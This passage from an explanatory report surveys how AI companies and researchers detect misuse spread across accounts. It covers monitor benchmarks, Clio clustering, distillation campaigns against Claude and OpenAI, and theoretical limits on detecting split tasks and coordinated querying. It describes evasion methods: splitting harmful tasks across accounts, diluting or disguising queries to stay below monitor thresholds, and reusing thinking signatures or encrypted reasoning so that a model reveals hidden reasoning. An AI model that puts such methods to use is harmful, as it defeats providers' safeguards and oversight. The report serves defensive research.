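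The results below are for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a small open model. AUC compares attack transcripts with harmless ones. Recall is at a false positive rate of at most 10% per transcript. The first flag is "in time" if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the end of the attack, using the best threshold within the same 10% limit.

| Monitor reads | Monitor judges | AUC, split tasks | Recall, split tasks | Flagged in time, split tasks | AUC, planted instructions |
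|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | Action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| Full history | Intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| Full history | Action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 |
| Extracted quotes | Suspicious behaviour | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |

For split tasks, judging intent and judging actions worked about equally well, although the intent monitor usually raised its first flag too early. Judging intent failed on planted instructions because the harmless transcripts contain the same instructions, which the agent ignores. The benchmark results therefore support judging actions mainly when the attacker is an outsider, whereas Magnet is meant for hostile users. Magnet also does not quite record harmful actions, since the components it records can each be harmless alone.

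The benchmark suggests that a compact record can work almost as well as the full history. When Gemma picked out revealing quotes from the conversation and then judged only those quotes and the user's first message, it did about as well as when it read everything. Qwen3.6 27B did somewhat worse with the quotes than with the full history (an AUC of 0.92 against 0.96).

Dilution had little effect here, unlike with the full log in CSTM-Bench. When Pramod and colleagues inserted harmless requests between the harmful ones, recall fell by only one to five points. But their transcripts each contain about 1,800 tokens of generated text, compared with a median of 35,000 tokens per history in CSTM-Bench, so there was much less text to obscure an attack.

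When Pramod and colleagues lowered the limit on false positives to 2%, closer to what a live service could tolerate, they found no usable threshold on Gemma for five of the six combinations of main monitor and attack type. Too many harmless transcripts received top scores. This is a bigger obstacle than the choice between a log, a list and an inventory.

Refusals show why an operator might want to track both intent and capability. A fully refused request adds nothing to an inventory of what the user has gathered, but it may reveal a lot about what the user wants. Liao and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% of the questions in their split attacks outright and partly refused another 19%, and that partial answers could still supply useful pieces. A monitor that treats every refusal as a success would miss those pieces.

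An operator can't tell a phisher from a web developer by capability alone, because both may have a login form, code that sends email and a hosted page. They differ in whose login page it is and who receives the email. Isak and Dressman recommend keeping intent and capability as separate signals that the operator can tune independently. The operator could sensibly use the inventory to choose which users to look at more closely, then have a judge model or a person examine what the components were for.

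Magnet also relies on experts having already listed the attack and on each attacker using one account. If an attack isn't listed, the inventory may stay empty. In the A to E example, an attacker who got A, B and C from one account and D and E from another would never reach 80% on either. Someone who got two of the components from a different company's model would also stay below 80%. Isak and Dressman leave both problems to future work. Sun and colleagues point out that monitors with a memory have done well in tests where the attacker shared answers only within the history the monitor could see.

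## What AI companies have found by comparing accounts

An AI company can look for misuse that no expert has listed in advance by grouping similar stored conversations and checking whether any group looks suspicious. Anthropic published a system for this, Clio, in December 2024.

### Sorting stored conversations with Clio

Suppose a spammer is behind 3,000 of a million conversations, each of which asks for an article that will rank highly in search results. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process that would handle them as follows:

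1. Clio extracts features from each conversation. Ordinary code counts the turns, and a language model answers set questions, such as what task the user asked for. For one spam conversation, the answer might be "write a keyword-heavy article about plumbers in Leeds".
2. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. It starts from a chosen number of centres, assigns every conversation to the nearest one and moves each centre to the average of its conversations. It repeats the last two steps until the clusters settle.
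4. A language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a summary. The title here might be "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (search engine optimisation).
5. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones, and draws them on a map. An analyst can colour the map by growth rate, for example, or by the share of requests that Claude refused.

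With 5,000 clusters, the average cluster would hold 200 conversations, so 3,000 near-identical requests would probably fill one or more clusters by themselves. Thirty such requests would go unnoticed in a cluster about writing blog posts. To protect privacy, Clio also discards clusters that come from very few accounts, which hides any campaign that uses only one or two.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, cheap enough to repeat often. But it works on past conversations and needs an analyst to notice a problem, so it can't intervene during an attack as Brown and colleagues' monitor does.

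To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic chats in several languages, starting from a list of broad categories. Clio had to build clusters from the chats alone and put them in the right broad categories. It got 94% right, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio categorizes ordinary use accurately, but it doesn't measure what share of campaigns Clio would catch. Clio could correctly put all of a spammer's chats under "Writing" without anyone noticing the spam.

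In real traffic, Clio found a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude.ai to write search-engine spam, and Anthropic banned them. The published results cover only individual users of Claude.ai, not business customers or people who connect programs to Claude through its API (application programming interface), a main route for distillers.

### Summaries of summaries

In early 2025 Anthropic researchers described a second method, hierarchical summarisation. They designed it for computer use, in which Claude looks at the screen, clicks and types. A language model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can start from an overview and work down to individual interactions.

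The researchers built it partly to detect harms that appear only in aggregate, such as click farms. One agent opening a page and clicking an advert is unremarkable, but an overview of 500 runs in which agents all clicked the same advert would reveal the scheme.

Later summaries can't recover anything the first one omits. If forty summaries each mention a network scan but not whose network it was, the overview can't show that all forty scans had the same target. Hierarchical summarisation, like a monitor with a memory, therefore depends on guessing which details will matter later. Anthropic's investigators used both Clio and hierarchical summarisation for a threat report published in spring 2025.

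### Distillation campaigns against Claude

The largest published cases found by comparing accounts involve distillation. A lab that wants millions of Claude's answers needs many accounts, partly because Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access in China. Labs there buy access from proxy services, which open accounts in bulk with false identities, stolen cards or stolen keys, and replace each account that Anthropic bans.

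In February 2026 Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, which it attributed to three Chinese labs:

| Lab | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical request patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, plus metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
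| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, shared infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Some of this evidence, such as a shared payment method, shows only that accounts belong together. Metadata that matches an employee's public profile also points to the lab behind them. This metadata mattered most for Moonshot, whose accounts were harder to recognise as one operation because it used hundreds of them, of various types, and reached Claude by several routes.

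Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A fast switch is weak evidence by itself, since many honest customers also move to a new model on the first day.

The campaigns that Anthropic reported in September 2026 were much larger. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Dividing exchanges by accounts shows how differently the labs spread their requests:

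| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu, cleaning extracted reasoning | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying customers' requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

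These averages are rough because accounts come and go during a campaign. But an account that makes 860 requests a day is a heavy user by most standards, while one that makes six looks ordinary. A rule based on each account's volume might catch Alibaba's accounts but would miss Moonshot's.

Alibaba's software added the same prompt to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. A simple count of repeated text, like the one DCC keeps for email, could find a prompt that arrives millions of times.

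The accounts were also grouped into pools, one of which had nearly 5,000 accounts and used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. (The 3,500 accounts in the table are only those behind the peak.) When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. That sudden move could have shown that the two pools were connected. Anthropic lists all these traits but doesn't say which ones it used to link the accounts.

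Moonshot's relay is a harder case for any method that compares what people ask. Its customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi, but Moonshot forwarded their requests to Claude, showed them Claude's replies and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests came from real people with unrelated jobs. One user was analysing surveillance footage of a single person, and another was building an internal system for a state-owned company. Clio would have spread these conversations across thousands of clusters, unless the relay left some mark on each request.

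The published links between the relay accounts come from account records instead. The accounts belonged to one proxy network, and most appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. Anthropic again doesn't say which trait it used to detect them. It generally uses metadata and irregular activity to find accounts that belong to proxy services, then works out which organisation is behind them before acting against the whole group.

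That last step is difficult because proxy services have many customers. Anthropic found that some accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who has correctly identified a proxy network may still blame the wrong lab for a particular request.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also reused Claude's "thinking signatures" across sessions. Claude gives API customers these signatures instead of its raw reasoning, and Anthropic's system uses them to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. The two labs saved the signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. A signature that Claude issued in one session and received in another links the two much more reliably than similar wording does. Anthropic's description doesn't make clear whether it used signatures to trace accounts.

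### Four prompts per user

In July 2026, OpenAI faced a similar trick from accounts that each did very little. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the accounts targeted its models' protected reasoning, an internal record of how a model works through a task. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another, where they asked the model to decrypt it and write it out.

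On July 24 and 25, OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted this pattern. Each user sent an average of four prompts over the two days, too few for any sensible usage limit to block. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI shut the operation down.

The accounts shared an extraction pattern, in which users asked for a block of OpenAI's own encrypted text to be decrypted. Such a request is odd even in a single session, so a per-session monitor could probably have flagged it if it had been set up to look for it. Counting the requests across accounts showed that the activity went beyond a few curious users, but not that they all worked together. OpenAI is unsure whether all the activity was related, and a trick that works can easily spread among strangers. Outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August.

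It is also unclear how quickly OpenAI detected the campaign. Johnson writes that OpenAI first spotted low-level activity on July 1, whereas OpenAI dates the "earliest observed activity" to the first week of July. Investigators could have found those early requests in old records after a later alarm, which may have come at any point in the roughly four-week campaign.

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory about large distillation campaigns by Chinese AI labs. It advises AI companies to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These signs fit Alibaba's accounts at their peak, but not an account that sends six requests a day or four prompts in two days.

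The agencies also recommend that AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers compare records. They say Chinese labs deliberately spread their requests over several providers and switch routes automatically when one provider blocks the traffic. Each provider therefore has only part of the campaign in its records, however well it links its own accounts.

### Anthropic's 90 to 99% reduction

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports early evidence that new defences cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the reduction is in the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract.

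This is a narrower measure than all harvested data, because distillers can still train on Claude's answers and on summaries of its reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Anthropic tested how much the full reasoning adds. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while a model trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Withholding the full reasoning therefore lowered the score by 8.6 points.

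Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose distillers were taking 100 million reasoning tokens a day, 80 million through accounts Anthropic had identified and 20 million through accounts it hadn't. If the new defences cut extraction through the identified accounts to 4 million and left the rest unchanged, Anthropic would measure a 95% reduction, but the true reduction would be 76%. Defences that apply to every customer probably also stop distillers Anthropic hasn't identified, so the gap could be much smaller.

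Most of the defences that 许 describes don't compare accounts at all:

- API accounts opened after August 31, 2026 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation with certain models, an edit that distillers used to make Claude reveal its reasoning.
- Older models can't read newer models' reasoning, and only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5.5.
- A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning, such as requests to translate it into another language.
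- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for the blocked requests.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack. In two hours, an account could complete about 70 exchanges at the average rate of Alibaba's accounts on their peak day.

OpenAI achieved a similar reduction in its own test of reasoning-extraction attacks. The average success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). Because OpenAI launched the attacks itself, the result doesn't depend on finding the distillers, but it covers only the techniques OpenAI thought to try.

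These results suggest that comparing accounts can reveal a technique nobody knew about, but that once a company knows the technique, blocking it in every session is usually quicker than tracing everyone who uses it. Comparing accounts becomes useful again when attackers find a new technique or no longer need one. For instance, Moonshot's relay could collect Claude's ordinary answers without any trick in the prompts.

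Anthropic says the classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%. If that rate is per request, a service that receives 100 million harmless requests would wrongly block up to 100,000 of them and, under the new rule, charge for them too. The rate is still far lower than in Brown and colleagues' test, where 4.30% of harmless conversations were wrongly flagged. But the classifier has an easier task, because honest customers have little reason to ask for Claude's hidden reasoning, while security professionals often ask for network scans.

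### Dating apps and stolen keys

A Chinese studio used Claude to run fake dating profiles, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for it in two weeks. Comparing conversations could show the scale of the operation but not the deception, because an honest companion app could produce just as many messages.

The studio had also used Claude to build the apps. Its developer documentation described a set of screens that appeared only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app, and its programmers varied the names in each app's code so that the stores wouldn't link the apps. A reviewer who compared this development work with the chats would have had much better evidence of fraud than the chats alone provided. Anthropic doesn't explain how it connected the two, although it lists a US proxy server that carried the operation's requests. It banned many throwaway organisations as well as accounts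 that the studio's employees held directly.

No AI company had the whole operation in its records. The studio used another company's model to suggest replies for the real people it hired, and an image model to make profile pictures. Anthropic passed details to the other providers.

In another case, Anthropic connected several groups of accounts to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. The affiliates used different tools and worked in different ways, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they belonged to one operation. That kind of evidence may be getting weaker, because two unrelated gangs could look alike if they downloaded the same program. In the same report, Anthropic warns that free attack software now gives anyone many of the same tools, and that sophistication is no longer a reliable guide to who is behind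 an attack.

Comparing accounts still mattered here because some of the attackers used their victims' accounts. They stole AI keys from companies they broke into and ran further attacks with them, in one case for about three weeks. Those sessions appeared under the victim's account in Anthropic's records, so grouping by account would mix the attack with the victim's ordinary work, and a ban would punish the victim. A monitor that groups sessions by target or method could link the attacker's sessions across accounts.

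Sometimes the best evidence linking accounts lies outside the AI company's records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes how investigators connected two clusters of accounts through their behaviour on the social network X. A ChatGPT account in one cluster wrote a post about US intelligence agencies hacking mobile networks, and fake-looking X accounts from the other cluster reposted it. Accounts from both clusters also quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. Facebook looked for the same kind of lockstep behaviour, but OpenAI could check for it only because the output appeared in public. Attackers don't usually post stolen password lists on X, so investigators can't rely on this check for that kind of attack.

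### Missed campaigns, mistaken bans and disputed names

No company has a complete list of the campaigns on its service, so none can calculate from its threat reports what share of them it detects. The increase from 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report to 151 million from Alibaba alone in September could reflect more distillation, better detection or both.

AI companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes those in its September report as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. For a separate analysis, it studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts it banned for this, chosen because it had enough detail about the attackers' techniques. Attackers who reveal little in each session, the ones pooled monitoring is meant to catch, are probably under-represented.

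The cases also don't show how often a monitor raised the alarm. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Like the GTG-1002 case, an investigation that began with a partner's tip provides little evidence about automatic detection.

Companies could estimate how many campaigns they miss by comparing lists of those they have found. Suppose Anthropic had found campaigns by ten labs and OpenAI by eight, with four labs on both lists. OpenAI would have found four of Anthropic's ten, or 40%. If it had also found 40% of all campaigns, its eight would imply a total of about 20, of which the two companies together had found 14 and missed six. The calculation assumes that the companies search independently and that all campaigns are equally easy to find. Neither is true at present.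 The companies share tips, which increases the overlap and makes the share of campaigns they find look higher than it is.

Mistaken bans are just as hard to count. OpenAI now removes entire networks of linked accounts, totaling thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). If 1% of 20,000 bans in a week were mistaken, 200 innocent users would lose access. To estimate the number of mistakes, OpenAI would have to re-examine a random sample of its bans, as Facebook did with SynchroTrap's, or at least publish how many people won appeals.

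Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had military uses. This suggests that searching by such a broad link can bring in many harmless cases. A connection to one of these institutions is therefore a reason to look more closely, but a poor reason to accuse anyone of weapons research.

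China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US accusations on September 9, 2026, saying that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

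Outsiders can't settle the dispute from what the companies have published. OpenAI blamed a "core cluster" of the July activity on people working for Moonshot, but Johnson points out that it gave no technical evidence. OpenAI told him it was withholding further details for security reasons. Anthropic describes its evidence in more detail, and the matches with staff profiles sound strong, but it hasn't released the metadata for anyone to check.

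The joint advisory isn't much help either, because some of its dates can't be right. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions of its models.

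## What cannot be detected when accounts cannot be linked

Most of the campaigns that AI companies have described left something that tied their accounts together, such as a payment card or a prompt that every account reused. Two papers from 2026 cover what a company can still detect when an attacker leaves no such link. Sun and colleagues study harmful tasks split into a few pieces, and Khilar studies distillation spread over many accounts.

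### Two worlds with the same logs

Suppose three accounts each ask an AI service for a different piece of code. Many programmers need each piece, but together the three make an attack tool. The accounts could belong to three strangers, or one person could have opened all three and be assembling the pieces on a home computer. The company's logs are identical in both cases, including the wording, times and account details.

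Because the logs are identical in both worlds, a monitor makes the same decisions in both. If it lets all three strangers have their code, it also lets the attacker have the whole tool. Sun and colleagues prove this for every possible monitor, however much computing power it has. Better analysis of the requests doesn't help, because embeddings, a judge model's scores and even the AI's internal activations all derive from those requests and are therefore the same in both worlds. A monitor that refuses everyone is safe in both worlds, but it still can't distinguish them.

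The proof covers attacks in which the service would refuse the harmful task if asked directly, and the attacker's own model is too weak to do it without help. Each piece is acceptable by itself, and the attacker combines the pieces where the company can't see. If the three accounts shared a payment card or always logged in minutes apart, the logs would be more likely in one world than in the other, and a monitor could use that difference.

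### The price of blocking one piece

A company that can't identify the attacker can still stop the attack by refusing everyone who asks for one of the pieces. For an attacker who asks for each piece once, Sun and colleagues calculate the best trade-off that any monitor can achieve:

attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the average number of harmless requests that the company refuses during one campaign. D is the number it would have to refuse to be certain of stopping every attack. Each task the company wants to prevent has a piece with the fewest harmless requests, and D is the sum of those lowest counts across all the tasks.

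Suppose ten harmless users ask for A, ten for B and ten for C, and an attacker who needs all three asks for each once. The company then has 11 requests for A and can't tell which is the attacker's. Refusing all 11 stops the attack but also turns away ten innocent people. The company doesn't need to block B or C as well, so D is 10, not 30.

| Harmless requests refused on average (B) | Attack success |
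|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 0% |

To get the 50% result, the company tosses a coin at the start of the campaign and refuses every request for A if the coin lands heads. No rule can do better, because any rule that refuses the attacker's request half the time must also refuse each of the ten lookalikes half the time, so it refuses five of them on average.

If the pieces differ in popularity, the company should block the rarest. With ten harmless requests for A, 40 for B and 200 for C, D is still 10. If nobody else wants A, the company can block it without refusing any harmless requests. The hardest attacks to stop are therefore those made only of popular pieces. Guarding against many tasks also means refusing more harmless requests, because the company doesn't know which task the attacker has chosen. With 100 separate tasks like the first example, D is 1,000, and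 refusing ten harmless requests lowers attack success only to 99%.

### When the harmless users are regulars

The calculation assumes that harmless requests come from accounts as unfamiliar as the attacker's. If all ten harmless requests for A instead come from one software team, whose accounts the company recognises as a group, the company can refuse each group's first request for A and allow later ones. It then refuses the only attempt of an attacker who uses a new account, and the team loses one request instead of ten.

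Sun and colleagues measured the difference on 91 harmful programming tasks, split into 365 pieces in total, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. When every harmless user arrived through a new account, stopping all the attacks meant refusing 1,998 harmless requests, or 17.5%. When the harmless requests for each piece came from one stable group, it meant refusing about 0.8%, or one request per task.

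Real traffic presumably lies in between. The researchers tried 800 random ways of grouping the harmless users and allowed the company to refuse 1% of those users' requests. The attack success rate was typically 80%, and in most cases between 36% and 91%. No AI company has published how often its ordinary users come back for the same kind of help, so outsiders cannot tell where a real service falls in that range.

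If attackers can keep trying after each refusal, their chance of success approaches 100%, even against the best possible monitor, for any fixed low rate of refusing harmless requests.

### Recognising the pieces but not the person

Tests by Sun and colleagues suggest that a better judge model would not solve the problem on its own. They gave a detector an answer key showing exactly which piece each request would supply. With one shared record for all accounts, the detector stopped every attack but refused 22% of the harmless requests for those pieces. With a separate record for each account, it refused no harmless users but stopped no attacks, because every piece went to a different account. A third detector, which was also told who would combine the answers, stopped every attack without refusing anyone else.

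The researchers also tested eight detectors without an answer key, allowing each to refuse at most 1% of harmless requests for the pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. On the main test, the best detector within both limits still let 97.6% of attacks succeed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the eight relied on a small judge model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. The harmless requests opened with background text that was nearly always longer than that, so the judge hardly ever reached the question. A stronger judge that read everything might do better, although the results with the answer key show that even perfect recognition would achieve little.

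The rate of wrongful refusals also depends on which harmless requests are counted. In one of the tests, requests for the pieces made up only 0.06% of harmless traffic. The detector with the shared record and the answer key refused about a quarter of them, which is less than 0.02% of all harmless requests. Sun and colleagues warn that such a figure understates the burden, because the refusals all fall on the few people who need those pieces for legitimate work. A company might reasonably accept that burden to avoid helping with a biological weapon, but refusing network scans would turn away the security professionals it most wants as customers.

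### The most distinctive ordinary group

A distillation campaign uses far more accounts than a three-piece attack, so the accounts may look unusual as a group even if each one looks normal. But benign coordination, such as a class doing the same homework, can make ordinary groups look unusual too. Khilar argues that a monitor can detect a campaign only if the campaign looks more unusual than every ordinary group active that week, and calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier.

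In one simulation, campaigns against an image classifier scored between 26 and 30 on a measure of how concentrated their queries were. Harmless groups of ten accounts with a shared interest scored higher, between 83 and 159. The detector caught every campaign among 100 accounts with no such groups, but none when one tight harmless group was present.

Khilar also gives a limit for the case where a group of ordinary users sometimes behaves exactly like the campaign:

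power ≤ α/π

Power is the chance of catching the campaign in a given week. α is the false-alarm chance the company accepts in a week without a campaign, and π is the share of such weeks in which the lookalike group appears.

Suppose the company accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, and a class whose homework looks just like distillation appears in 20% of weeks. The chance of catching the campaign is then at most 5%. A test that caught the campaign half the time would also go off in half of the weeks with the class, which is 10% of all weeks and ten times the limit. If the class appeared in 2% of weeks, the chance of catching the campaign could be as high as 50%. A company that accepted false alarms in 10% of weeks could also reach 50%, but it would flag the class more often than anyone else.

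The limit applies only to an exact match. If some difference remains, a monitor can accumulate evidence over the weeks, as in Wald's test.

### Seventeen weeks of real conversations

To test how much the barrier matters in practice, Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and treated each internet address as an account. Each planted campaign had 50 accounts, which together sent about 1,640 queries a week. That is about 33 per account, in line with ordinary users. The monitor works in four steps:

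1. The monitor combines the embeddings of an account's queries into a fingerprint of its topics.
2. The monitor subtracts what was normal over the previous four weeks, which leaves the account's deviation from ordinary traffic.
3. It looks for a group of accounts that deviate in similar ways.
4. It scores the group and raises an alarm if the score is higher than 99% of the scores from past weeks.

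Step 3 can compare either the size of the deviations or only their direction. Comparing only direction makes it harder to hide a campaign among everyday questions. Suppose an account's deviation is 6 for algebra and 2 for geometry. If half of its queries were everyday questions, the deviation might shrink to 3 and 1, but its direction would stay the same. Comparing only direction also keeps the monitor from focusing on individuals who ask about a single subject, such as chemistry, and whose deviation is large but shared by few other accounts.

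Khilar developed the method on 24 weeks of data. Results on those weeks are probably too optimistic, because Khilar used them to make the design choices. Khilar therefore froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks that were not used to develop it. The table compares three versions. The first picks a group mainly by the size of the deviations, the second picks one by direction alone, and the third examines up to 20 groups by direction and keeps the highest score.

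| What the accounts sent | Size | Direction | Up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems for distillation | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Half maths problems, half everyday questions | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Questions chosen to resemble real users' closely | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| A legitimate benchmark, run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| A legitimate benchmark, run from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |
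| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

All three versions caught simple campaigns in most weeks, although detectors that judged accounts separately had caught almost none in the earlier data. The false alarm rate was nearly twice the 1% target, and Khilar advises companies to plan for that.

The benchmark rows are the biggest problem for a company that wants to act on these alarms, because a customer testing a model on school maths from ten accounts set off the alarm as often as a distiller did. Khilar designed the scoring to pick up traits of machine-generated training data, but on the earlier weeks human-written questions triggered it more often (94%) than generated ones (79%). The monitor detects groups of accounts that share an unusual topic, whatever their reason.

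The barrier to detection also changes over time. Khilar measured the ratio of the strongest shared pattern among real accounts to the strongest one left after shuffling the queries among accounts at random. A ratio of 1 would mean that ordinary users were no more coordinated than chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the earlier weeks and 2.22 in the later ones. The third version caught 36–42% of the half-disguised campaigns in the earlier weeks but none in the later ones, when the planted accounts no longer scored higher than the most distinctive ordinary groups. A company that wants to know what such a monitor could catch will have to measure this ratio repeatedly on its own traffic.

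### Few attackers among many accounts

The planted accounts made up 14–50% of accounts in these tests. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 attackers would be 0.05%. When attackers made up 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no usable detector, because each one either raised too many false alarms or missed too many campaigns.

This failure comes from the available methods and, unlike the α/π limit, may not be permanent. When Khilar built crowds of up to 10,000 accounts and gave the scoring step the planted accounts, the planted group scored above the threshold at every crowd size. The original detector missed the group because it picked other accounts to score. The version that examines up to 20 groups found at least 93% of undisguised campaigns in the largest crowd, but only with thresholds set from the test data, which a live service can't do. With thresholds that a company could set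 in practice, its false alarm rate was at least 5%.

A real crowd of that size might be even harder. Khilar filled the large crowds by mixing accounts from different weeks of the year, which breaks up groups such as a class with a Friday deadline.

### What evasion costs the attacker

An attacker who evades detection may collect less useful data. Khilar trained a small model on the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected, then tested it on school maths problems. Before training, the model solved 3.5% of them. Training on data from 3,000 queries of the easily detected campaign raised that score by 10.4 percentage points. The largest gain from any campaign that evaded every detector was 4.4 points, or 42% as much.

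That 42% is not a reliable upper limit. The 4.4-point gain is about 18 problems out of 400, and it comes from two training runs of one model on one test. A different model, which already had much of the skill, gained 9.8 points from only 100 queries, and disguising the queries did not measurably reduce its gain. A lab with a strong model of its own may often be in a similar position to that second model. The evading campaigns also did poorly because they ran short of useful questions that looked like real users' questions. A lab relaying its own customers' requests doesn't have that shortage.

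Khilar also calculates how much an attacker could take while remaining hidden from an ideal monitor that already knows which accounts to watch:

extra useful queries ≈ √(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

Here p is the share of ordinary queries that would be useful to the attacker, n is the number of queries sent, and α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. In WildChat, about 1.48% of queries were useful. An attacker who sends 19,680 queries over 12 weeks can include about 291 useful ones by matching the rate of ordinary users, and can add only about 51 more. Sending four times as many queries would only double the extra 51. But a real company doesn't know which accounts to watch, so a real attacker could send more useful queries.

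### Why companies still catch campaigns

Brown and colleagues' monitor caught most of the split attacks in its tests, and AI companies have traced campaigns that used thousands of accounts. Both results are consistent with these limits, because those attackers were easier to tell apart from other users.

In Brown and colleagues' tests, agents carried out the attack themselves. Requests about one target have few harmless lookalikes, so D is small and blocking them stops few harmless requests. For example, few people outside a company want a list of its login pages, whereas many programmers want code that reads a log file. The agents' tool calls also record their actions and targets. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately filled their harmless traffic with requests for the same pieces their attacker requests, and the attacker completes the harmful task out of sight. Their limits on detection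 apply better to someone who collects general-purpose parts than to someone who directs agents against a particular victim.

Large campaigns also tend to leave links. Anthropic attributed the distillation campaigns it reported in February 2026 partly by matching internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Khilar writes that a fixed prompt linked Alibaba's accounts, although Anthropic doesn't say which trait it used. Separate cards, devices and connections for thousands of accounts would be expensive, so it isn't surprising that distillers don't fully separate their accounts. A person who needs only three accounts can do so more easily. We can't tell from published cases how many attackers have kept their accounts unlinked, since a campaign with no links is the least likely to be reported.

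Linking even some of a campaign's accounts can make the content of requests much more useful for finding the rest. Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, as if payment records had already exposed them. Adding the 50 accounts whose deviations were most similar to theirs recovered 96–100% of the whole campaign, in crowds of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. Attackers were at most 2% of those crowds, a level at which the monitor had no usable setting by itself. The test assumed that the company knew the campaign's size, so a live service would do somewhat worse. This result is still the best reason to run both kinds of monitoring together.

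### Identity checks and the price of an account

Both papers conclude that a company that cannot link accounts needs evidence from outside the requests. The most direct evidence is who owns each account. If the company knew that one person owned the three accounts asking for A, B and C, it could keep a single record for them and refuse the last request.

Current checks fall short of that. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, describes platforms that authenticate customers and keep request logs traceable to them, which is less than the full checks banks must run. Anthropic collects identity documents or biometric data only in certain circumstances. In February 2026 it strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

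An identity check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. Attackers get around the check through resellers, stolen keys or recruited friends. Stricter checks also shut out honest people who lack the right documents or don't want to hand them over.

A company that cannot link accounts can instead make new ones expensive. If each account cost $20, someone using 5,000 accounts to distill a model would pay $100,000, and would have to pay again to replace any that were banned. Someone splitting a harmful task across three accounts would pay only $60, so the price would deter distillation far more than small split attacks. Limiting what new accounts can do until they have a history would help against both, because it would bring traffic closer to the case where harmless users are regulars, but legitimate new customers would also have to wait for full access.

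### Authorisation for risky work

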